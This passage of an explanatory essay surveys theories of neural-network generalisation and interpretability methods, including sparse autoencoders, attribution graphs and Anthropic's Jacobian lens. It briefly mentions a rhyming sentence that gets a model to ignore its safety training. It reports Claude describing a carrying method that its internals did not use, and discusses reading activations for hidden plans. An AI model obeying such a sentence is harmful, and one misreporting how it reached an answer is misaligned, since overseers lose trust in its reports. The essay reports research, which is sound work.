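An error rate can't exceed 1, so only the bound in the first row guarantees anything. The one-kilobyte network is invented, but the table shows how the bound can differ between Zhang and colleagues' two runs even though they used the same architecture. A network that has memorised random labels has to store them, and random labels can't be compressed.

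Wilson cites work that adapted these bounds to next-token prediction and obtained meaningful guarantees for large language models with billions of weights. The guarantees cover new text from the same source as the training text, so they don't extend to new kinds of question.

The bound also doesn't explain why training produces compressible models, which is the main puzzle. It implies only that such a model will generalise if its training loss is low. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* makes the related point that a soft preference prevents overfitting only if it happens to suit the problem. Wilson is probably right that the random-label result needs no new kind of statistics. But researchers still have to explain where real networks get their preference, and Wilson himself considers networks' ability to learn useful representations distinctive.

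### Trading accuracy against room

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which measures how much room a solution takes up in weight space. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge applied it to Turing machines.

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its loss is w². The loss is below 0.0001 when w is between −0.01 and 0.01. If the loss is w⁴, that range is ten times as wide, from −0.1 to 0.1. In general, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of weights, but in a neural network it can be far lower because many changes to the weights barely affect the output.

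The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which considers all weights at once and favours each setting in proportion to e^(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L is the average loss. Around any one solution, only weights within about 1/n of the lowest loss count for much, and they fill a volume of about n^(−λ). Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives the solution's free energy:

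F ≈ nL + λ log n

The learner favours the solution with the lowest free energy. In the following example, the simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 20, while the complex one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 60:

| Examples | Solution | nL | λ log n | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Simple | 5,100 | 184 | 5,284 |
| 10,000 | Complex | 5,000 | 553 | 5,553 |
| 100,000 | Simple | 51,000 | 230 | 51,230 |
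| 100,000 | Complex | 50,000 | 691 | 50,691 |

With 10,000 examples, the learner prefers the simple solution, even though it fits slightly worse. By 100,000 examples, the small difference in loss has added up to 1,000, and the learner prefers the complex solution. The preference switches at about 43,000 examples, and it switches abruptly because it depends exponentially on free energy.

This formula gives a precise reason to favour simple solutions when data are scarce but not when they are plentiful. But gradient descent follows a single path and may never reach the region with the lowest free energy. The formula also describes what happens as the number of examples grows, not as training makes more updates on the same data. Researchers have estimated λ in small transformers trained on text by sampling weights near the trained ones. A low estimate is consistent with the theory, but doesn't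 show that training ended at those weights because λ was low.

### The optimiser's path

Other researchers look for the bias in the path that gradient descent takes. The toy model from earlier, with output w × input + b and one training example, shows such an effect. When both numbers started at 0, gradient descent ended at w = 2.4 and b = 1.2, which has the smallest sum of squares, 7.2, of all the pairs that fit the example. From the other starting point, it reached w = 0.4 and b = 5.2, with a sum of squares of 27.2. Training included no penalty for large weights, but every update moved the two numbers in the same fixed proportion, so from zero they could only reach the smallest solution. Zhang and colleagues point to this effect in linear models generally, but note that it doesn't explain why some architectures generalise better than others.

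The best-known proposal for deep networks is the flat-minima hypothesis, which *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) outlines. Engineers usually train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each update from a small random batch of examples, so every update is partly noise. According to the hypothesis, this noise steers training towards flat regions, where the loss rises slowly in every direction. Flatness is linked to description length, because weights in a flat region need less precision and so take fewer bits to write down.

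However, flatness depends on how a network's weights are scaled. Take a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, with the loss (ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function, so they generalise equally well. Yet the maximum curvature of the loss is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. Flatness, measured as simple curvature, therefore can't be what makes a network generalise, although a measure that allows for such rescaling might be a better explanation.

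Litman and Guo (2026) explain the role of noise differently in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*. A real pattern pushes the weights in a consistent direction in batch after batch, while the quirks of individual examples push them in varying directions. After 10,000 updates of equal size, consistent pushes add up to 10,000 steps, whereas random ones typically leave the weights about 100 steps from where they began. The model therefore learns patterns faster than it memorises quirks. Litman and Guo also prove that in directions where training doesn't reduce the loss at all, the remaining training error has no effect on predictions for new inputs.

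A modified version of the Adam optimiser applies this idea by updating a weight only if the examples in a batch agree well enough on the direction. It made grokking happen five times sooner. It also improved finetuning on unreliable human preferences with DPO, a common method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. This supports the mechanism, since the change works by filtering out disagreement between examples. However, the DPO result only tests finetuning, and doesn't show that the same process explains what a model learns from trillions of tokens.

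Researchers disagree about how much the optimiser's path matters. Mingard and colleagues' predictions worked without any details of the optimiser, which suggests that in small networks the map from weights to functions mostly determines which solution training finds. Mingard's group allows that the optimiser may matter more in large networks, where learning useful features is probably more important.

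### Attempts at a single theory

Litman and Guo present their work as covering grokking, memorisation of noise and several other puzzles. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, also aim for a broad account, but they measure the complexity of each trained network separately, using the features it learned in each layer. They report generalisation guarantees that are orders of magnitude tighter than those based on model size or the size of the weights. Their theory is for fully connected networks, which lack the attention layers of a transformer.

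*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proposes measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has. Writing out *Hamlet* takes many thousands of characters, but "Text of Hamlet" is enough for someone who has memorised it. This could matter a lot for finetuning, where a rule might be easy to learn because the model already contains most of it. The optimal learner in this theory is still a version of Solomonoff induction, which is impossible to compute.

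No theory is generally accepted yet. Zhao's survey *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes partly overlapping research programmes, each of which identifies a real mechanism under its own assumptions.

### When the simpler rule is wrong

Most of these theories are about new examples of the same sort as the training data. On other inputs, a bias towards simplicity can make a model generalise worse. Suppose a learner has to recognise strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and is trained on every string of up to four characters. The rule "accept only 01 and 0011" fits all of them, and may be shorter than a rule that compares the two counts. If it is, a learner that prefers the shorter rule will wrongly reject 000111.

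*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and then tests the problem in six-layer transformers. The task was to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit at each step. For add(square(double(2)), 1), the steps give 4, then 6 (the last digit of 16), then 7. One kind of model learned from a full chain of thought, with every step of the calculation in its context. The other, a recursive model, had only the current subproblem in its context and passed the answer back.

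Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one case, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer, so a model could copy it instead of calculating. They then tested the models on expressions where the two differed:

| | Chain of thought | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the shortcut intact | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with the shortcut broken | 7.0% | 87.3% |

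On the broken examples, the chain-of-thought model gave the copied value 92.7% of the time, so it had learned to copy. Across six shortcuts, chain-of-thought models scored at least 99.7% with the shortcut intact and between 0.3% and 14.7% without it.

They also failed without a planted shortcut. In another experiment, the training calculations were at most 595 tokens long. On calculations 25% to 50% longer than that, the chain-of-thought model got 24.5% right and the recursive model got 99.3% right.

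The chain-of-thought models failed even though they could have represented the correct rule. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer reading the whole calculation can imitate the recursive one with only slightly more layers and a constant factor more weights. They attribute the failure to a bias towards simplicity, which favoured the shortcut because it had a shorter description. The experiments fit this explanation well, but they measured which rule the models followed, not how many bits it took to describe each rule. The models were also small and trained only on this task. A large pretrained model might already contain procedures for arithmetic, which could make the correct rule easier to learn than the shortcut.

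## How far the comparison with brains holds

People often say that developers grow language models instead of building them, and that this makes a model about as hard to understand as a brain. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg makes the comparison with a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works. The reasoning behind such comparisons goes roughly like this:

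1. People who design something divide it into parts that they can follow.
2. A search that tests only how well something works need not do this.
3. Training finds networks, and evolution finds brains, by searches of this kind.
4. So both networks and brains are opaque.

The forum essay *Search versus design* describes design as a loop in which an engineer builds something that works, then rearranges it into parts that each have a short, accurate description. For example, a programmer who uses a database needs to know that one command adds a row and another returns it, but not which bits change in memory. Training is also a loop, but nothing in it rewards parts that are easy to describe. The essay argues that because the great majority of possible programs are tangled, a process that doesn't aim for clarity will almost always produce a tangled program.

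The essay's example is a network trained to sort lists of whole numbers. Even if it passes every test, the results don't show what it will do with a list longer than any it was tested on. To be sure that it sorts longer lists correctly, someone would have to take the network apart and check that its parts together carry out a correct sorting method.

### Evolved things with readable parts

Animals don't fit this argument well. They evolved by trial and error, yet they have separate parts with different functions, such as bones that hold them up, muscles that pull on the bones, and a gut that digests food in stages. One likely reason is that separate parts make improvements easier to find, because a change that improves the heart is more useful if it doesn't also alter the liver.

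So a search can produce readable parts without selecting for them, though this seems to depend on the kind of search. The orderly skull-drawing network described earlier also came from a search, which began by breeding small networks and added neurons over the generations. A new neuron could therefore build on a symmetrical pattern that an earlier one already produced. Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms to produce disorder like the other network's when they optimise for one fixed objective, so they don't attribute that disorder to gradient descent alone.

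Living things are readable only up to a point, though. Biologists have studied trees for centuries and are still working out their mechanisms. Design doesn't guarantee clarity either, since programs become hard to follow when programmers keep adding code without reorganising it. The argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that a trained network is readable, but it can't show that the network is unreadable, and researchers have to examine the network's internals to find out.

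The comparison between training and evolution is also inexact, because evolution doesn't set the strength of each connection in a brain. It selects genes, which lay down the anatomy and the rules for learning, and the brain learns much of the rest from experience. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that human DNA holds at most about 6 billion bits. By comparison, the 32 billion weights of the Olmo 3 model take up 512 billion bits at 16 bits each. In Lillicrap and Kording's analogy, genes correspond roughly to the code engineers write, and what a brain has learned corresponds to a network's weights.

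### What exactly is opaque

In the Harvard Gazette's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, calls a model a "glass box" rather than the usual "black box", because researchers can see all the numbers inside it but don't yet know what they mean.

Suppose a model with published weights is asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and it answers "Camilo José Cela". A researcher can list every multiplication that led to the name and repeat the calculation exactly. But the list doesn't show whether the model first worked out the year or had memorised the answer. To explain the answer, the researcher would need a much shorter description that identifies the steps that mattered and correctly predicts what would change the result.

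*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already asked what it would mean to understand an artificial network when researchers know all its connections and its entire training experience. Lillicrap and Kording answer that understanding requires a compact description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, and a network that plays Go well probably has to reflect much of the game's complexity. Everyday knowledge is hard to compress too. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and nobody could work out these facts from a general principle.

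Some neuroscientists hope to describe the brain at a middle level, much as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of tracking every atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this would work for complicated tasks, because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They recommend studying how networks and brains learn, since a network's learning rules, architecture and loss function can be described in a few pages.

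That advice has limits, because the same code can produce a network that generalises or one that only memorises, as the random-label experiment showed. Lillicrap and Kording also set a high standard when they say a useful description would let engineers write a powerful network without training it. The network that adds modulo 113 arguably meets this standard, because someone could now write its sines and cosines by hand, but its task has a very short rule. A partial explanation would be enough for many purposes, just as a doctor can explain why a patient is anaemic without a complete account of the human body.

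### The microprocessor experiment

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience would find a system's compact description when it has one. They applied the methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It was the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall starting up. They treated each game as a behaviour, and each switch of a transistor from off to on as a nerve impulse.

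The researchers knew that a good answer would describe how the chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. For example, its arithmetic unit might add the numbers in two registers, which each store one byte. A good answer would also explain that the arithmetic unit is made of adders, the adders of logic gates, and the gates of transistors.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording tested the chip in the same way, jamming each transistor on in turn and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Jamming made no difference for 1,565 transistors, while 1,560 were necessary for all three games and 200 for two of them. The remaining 186 were necessary for only one game. These belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which one game happened to need at that point and the others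 didn't, but a researcher who didn't know the chip might have concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

The other six methods also found real patterns:

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by how they are connected | Several apparent types | There is only one physical type |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few respond strongly to particular brightnesses | The five shown as examples don't directly control brightness |
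| Look for joint patterns across 64 transistors | Pairs are barely correlated, but the group is far from independent | Brain recordings look much the same, although the chip's parts interact very simply |
| Average the activity in each region | Regions have their own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | The registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it doesn't affect them | The influence runs both ways |
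| Reduce all the activity to six underlying signals | Some follow the chip's clock or its switching between reading and writing | These signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording already had the state of every transistor at every moment, so more data wouldn't have helped. The games the chip ran used many of its functions at once, which made the effects of damage hard to interpret. Jonas and Kording suggest it would have helped to control exactly which instructions the chip was running, or to know in advance that processors contain adders and look for one.

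Engineers designed this chip with distinct, named parts, and the methods still missed most of them. So when a method finds no clear organisation in a neural network, it may have missed organisation that is there. But the experiment is not evidence that networks have such parts. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, where a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor and behaves less predictably. They also describe their use of the methods as naive.

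People who study neural networks can already do much of what Jonas and Kording wished for. They can give a model two prompts that differ by a single number, or train a small network on one task, guess its algorithm and test the guess. But by 2019 researchers had been examining neural networks for years, and Lillicrap and Kording still considered them about as mysterious as ever.

### Shared methods and shared mistakes

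Many interpretability methods closely resemble methods in neuroscience. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes probing as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, which neuroscientists use on brain scans. Interpretability researchers also borrow theories from neuroscience. For example, Anthropic researchers have reported a "global workspace" in language models.

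Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, show that neuroscience and interpretability are prone to the same errors. One is to assume that a system uses any information a probe can detect. Researchers can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Language models can likewise encode linguistic properties that they don't need for the task they were trained on.

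Disabling part of a brain or network can also mislead researchers about how important that part is. When researchers suddenly silence one of the song regions in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing suffers immediately, but it recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disrupts circuits further along, so it can make a region look more essential than it is. In transformers, the error can go the other way, because later parts of the network may partly compensate when researchers switch off an attention head, which makes the head look less important than it was.

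Comparing several interventions can show how parts of a system affect each other. In mice, neurons on both sides of a motor area become active before a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its normal activity soon returned, but when they silenced both, normal activity had not returned by the end of the waiting period before the movement. The two sides can therefore restore each other's activity, which silencing only one could not have shown.

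### Where networks are easier to study, and where they aren't

Researchers who have a model's weights can record every activation, whereas Jonas and Kording noted in 2017 that most brain recordings covered hundreds of cells for tens of minutes. Researchers with the weights can also rerun the same input under identical conditions, change any number inside the network, and then restore it. If the developers saved copies of the model during training, researchers can see when a mechanism appeared, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this access as unparalleled. Developers control this access, however, and outsiders can't examine the weights of most leading models.

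Neuroscience also has advantages over interpretability. Anatomists have had centuries to map brains, whose basic plan doesn't change from year to year. Interpretability researchers have little agreement even on basic concepts, and AI companies release new models every few months. Claude 3.5 Haiku was already five months old when Anthropic published a long study of it in March 2025, and the company has replaced it several times since.

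How much this matters depends on whether findings carry over to new models. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, even when different components carry it out. As a small example, the modular addition networks all used the same trigonometric method with different frequencies. If this holds widely, researchers won't have to start again with each new model, though they may have to find which components carry out the algorithm.

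### Biology or physics?

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic study (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), compares training to evolution because both are simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms. It suggests that features are a model's basic units, as cells are an organism's, but warns against taking this literally because features, unlike cells, don't yet have a precise definition. The researchers' tools gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

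Emmanuel Ameisen, one of the researchers, said on an O'Reilly podcast that his team looks for parts of a model that respond in certain situations, then switches them off to see what changes. He said people might study a mouse this way but wouldn't normally analyse a program like this. Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism* quotes his colleague Josh Batson as saying the work is "not like math or physics". These claims are about research methods and don't require a model to work like a brain.

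The forum essay *Interpretability through two lenses* favours a more physics-like approach. It objects that the biological approach produces millions of features, which can combine into an astronomical number of circuits, and proposes looking instead for a few general laws like those of thermodynamics. As early evidence, it cites studies in which different networks followed similar paths during training and ended up with similar representations.

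One reader objected that such laws would average away the details that matter most for safety. If a single rhyming sentence can get a model to ignore its safety training, a measure that summarises millions of weights in one number will probably miss the reason. The biological approach is better suited to finding such details, but researchers using it need to know which parts of a model to study, and they still disagree about whether single neurons qualify. Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued in October 2026 that most neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

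## Reading neurons, features and circuits

The simplest way to look inside a language model is to study one neuron. In a transformer, a neuron is one of the numbers in the middle of an MLP, where the vector has the most entries. A researcher runs the model on a large collection of text, finds the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, and guesses what they have in common.

Guessing what a neuron represents is often difficult. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, Anthropic researchers found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons polysemantic when they seem to have several unrelated meanings. If most neurons are like this, a researcher who sees that one is active learns little about what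 the model is processing.

### Three features in two dimensions

The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A feature is a property the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean", and the hypothesis treats each one as a direction in activation space.

Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to represent three features. It can place them 120° apart:

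A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the active features as the sum of their vectors. To read one feature, it takes the dot product of this sum with that feature's vector (multiplying matching entries and adding the products) and sets a negative result to zero.

| Active features | Stored vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
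| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that is active alone keeps its full strength. When two are active together, each loses half its strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on about one input in 3,400, compared with half of all inputs if each is active 50% of the time.

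Representing more features with the same neurons makes the confusion worse. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example with five concepts in two neurons, where activating "dog" and "heart" together might produce "apple". Large networks have much more room. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of only about 0.03, so a network could fit far more than 1,000 features with little overlap between any two. These small overlaps still add up when many features are active at once.

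A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a network uses superposition. The forum essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways such neurons can arise. In the simplest, the features don't line up with the neurons. If two neurons represent one feature as (0.71, 0.71) and another as (0.71, −0.71), the first neuron responds to both features. But the two directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and there are no more features than neurons.

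### Sparse autoencoders

If features don't line up with neurons, researchers need another way to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train on the first one's activations. It takes in an activation vector x, for example from the residual stream after a middle layer, and produces a long list of feature strengths, f, and a reconstruction of the original vector, x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

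x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list f is much longer than x, with millions of entries for a large model, but nearly all of them should be zero for any given input. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both matrices and both b vectors to minimise this loss over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

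The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ balances the two terms. The columns of W_dec are fixed at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making f smaller and the columns longer. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature, as they would for a neuron, or have a language model describe the feature.

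The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate a feature's strength, even when the activation contains no other features. If the true strength is 1 and the autoencoder assigns f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder assigns a strength of 0.9, and it sets any feature weaker than 0.1 to zero. Some later designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalising strength.

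The penalty can also create features that the model doesn't use. In the two-dimensional example, A and B together produce the vector (0.5, 0.87). The penalty is 2λ if the autoencoder describes this vector as A plus B, but only λ if it uses a single extra feature that points in the vector's direction. If A and B occur together often enough, the autoencoder may therefore learn a separate feature for the combination, even though the network stores only A and B.

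Problems like these helped end the early enthusiasm for the method. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same model got different features. Features that had seemed precise also turned out to be vague. One labelled "God", for example, might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

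### What the reconstruction leaves out

To see how much an autoencoder misses, researchers put its reconstruction back into the model in place of the real activations and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They often report the result as "loss recovered":

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstructed) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_zero is the model's loss with the activations set to zero. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, and rises to 2.5 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros. The loss recovered is then 95%. But even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure, because setting the residual stream to zero destroys nearly everything the model has computed so far.

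In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq objects that nobody can interpret the percentage without knowing the original loss and the zero baseline. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is also much more serious than one from 4.5 to 5.0. An autoencoder that found only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. Researchers can put the loss on a meaningful scale by comparing it with that of weaker models. In 2024, OpenAI researchers ran GPT-4 on reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features and found that it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

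### Do the features help?

In 2025, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers, whose weights were still random. The usual summary scores were often too crude to distinguish these autoencoders from those for trained transformers, even though some features of the trained transformers clearly came from learned computation. One possible reason is that text has a structure of its own, which random layers largely preserve.

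Commentators compared this to a brain-imaging study in which careless statistics produced apparent activity in a dead salmon. One commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automated system that described and scored the features. That explanation partly defends the autoencoders, but it also casts doubt on other studies that relied on similar scores.

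Other researchers tested whether the features were useful in practice. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The AxBench study compared ways of steering a model, which means changing its behaviour by altering its activations or its prompt, and found that even simple methods outperformed sparse autoencoders. A later paper replied that sparse autoencoders can outperform those methods. In *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), an adviser of the AxBench researchers describes writing a rap to defend them that ended up criticising both sides.

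Supporters of autoencoders also argue that these comparisons favour probes. A researcher has to decide what a probe should detect and collect labelled examples of it, whereas an autoencoder can find properties that nobody thought to look for. This is a good reason to use autoencoders for exploration, but it doesn't show that their features are the model's real units.

Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study and now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, has moved his team away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes choosing smaller problems that matter for the safety of current models and where the team can measure whether a method works.

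### Attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active at one point in a model, but not how they lead to an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs to trace this process for a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The method starts with a replacement model. To build it, the researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of the original model's MLPs instead of copying its own input. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

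For each prompt, they then adjust the replacement so that its output matches the real model's exactly. They hold the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each of the others) and the rescaling factors at the values from the real run, and add an error term wherever the transcoder was wrong. With all of this fixed, each feature's input before its nonlinear step is a simple sum, and one feature contributes to another by:

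contribution = strength of the first feature × fixed weight between them

The graph shows these contributions as arrows from the words of the prompt through the features to the next token. The researchers remove weak arrows, group similar features by hand, and test the result by suppressing or strengthening those features in the original model.

One of their graphs shows how Claude adds 36 and 59. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for a sum of roughly 92. At the same time, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to one for a sum ending in 5. These two paths meet at 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in quite different texts, including one where the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school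 method of carrying the 1, but they found no evidence of that method in the graph.

This account resembles the bundles of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models, but a researcher can also use its arrows to predict which later features should change when they suppress an earlier one.

The published graphs come mostly from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method gave satisfying results. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, a graph can show what information moved between words but not why it moved. Error terms can also account for a large share of the effect, and nobody knows what they represent. For a smaller model, a replacement without error terms chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. People needed hours to understand a graph, even for prompts of a few dozen words.

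### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It turns the residual stream at a given layer and position into a ranked list of words, without needing a second network.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step directly to the residual stream from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between. This works well near the end of the model but poorly in earlier layers, which may represent the same thing in different coordinates. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by estimating what the remaining layers usually do.

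If a researcher nudges the stream at layer ℓ, the stream at the final layer moves too, both at the same position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the matrix that gives the size of each such movement for a very small nudge. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains, the lens uses the average Jacobian over 1,000 prompts, all positions t in them, and all positions t′ from t onwards:

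J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

readout = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ and norm is the model's usual rescaling. W_U is the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Averaging across prompts separates what an activation generally represents from how the model uses it in one prompt. Suppose nudging the activation in a certain direction raises the score for "France" by 0.3 in every prompt, and raises the score for "Paris" by 2 but only in the 5% of prompts that ask about capitals. The average effects across all prompts are 0.3 and 0.1, so the lens associates that direction with "France".

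In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens's top word across several layers was "orange", although the model's output contained nothing about fruit.

### Is there a workspace inside the model?

More broadly, the paper claims that a small set of representations supports both what a model can report and much of the reasoning it does not write out. It compares this set to the global workspace, an idea from neuroscience that information becomes conscious when many separate brain processes can use it.

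The lens provides one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The paper uses the name J-space for all the combinations of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of the activations accounts for at most 10% of their variance across inputs.

To test whether the model's reports depend on the J-space, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the soccer vector with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They also took concept vectors obtained without the lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the part outside.

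This result is partly built into the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words. The experiments on reasoning are better evidence, since they change a word the lens reads but the model doesn't say at that point. In one, Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "night", and the lens read "fight" at the start of the second line. Replacing it with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it. The paper reports similar effects on questions that take two steps to answer.

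Some tasks don't depend on the J-space even when the relevant word is in it. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the Spanish vector for the French one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence had been inserted. The results were similar across eight passages.

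The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space vectors at every position across a range of layers, not counting those for words the model was about to say. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it became much worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. It did better on mathematical problems when it could write out the steps, which suggests that the written text served some of the same functions as the J-space.

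A workspace should also make the same information available for many purposes. To test this, the researchers swapped one concept for another in 16 types of prompt, for example replacing France with China in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. The model's top answer matched the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens has the wrong vectors for them.

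The paper describes the lens as approximate and incomplete. Apart from some experimental extensions, the lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Those layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens may fail there.

An experiment that didn't use the lens suggests something does change at that depth. The researchers blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38% of the way through the model, they jumped to one country or the other.

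The comparison with the brain is also limited. A transformer has no obviously separate specialist processors, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones within a forward pass, whereas the theory relies on signals that loop back. The paper takes no position on whether models have subjective experience. Its main results come from Anthropic's closed models. Elie applied the lens to open models in six experiments in *J-space, open models*, but says that an AI agent ran them almost autonomously and that the designs may not make sense to an expert.

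A word such as "trick" in the lens's readout is a good reason to investigate whether a model has a hidden plan. If no such word appears, that is only weak evidence that there is no plan, because most of the activation lies outside the J-space and a plan may involve ideas that have no single-token name.

### The case for going back to neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because neurons seemed impossible to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. He had helped establish the older view in 2020, when he and other researchers presented InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron as a mixture of unrelated concepts.

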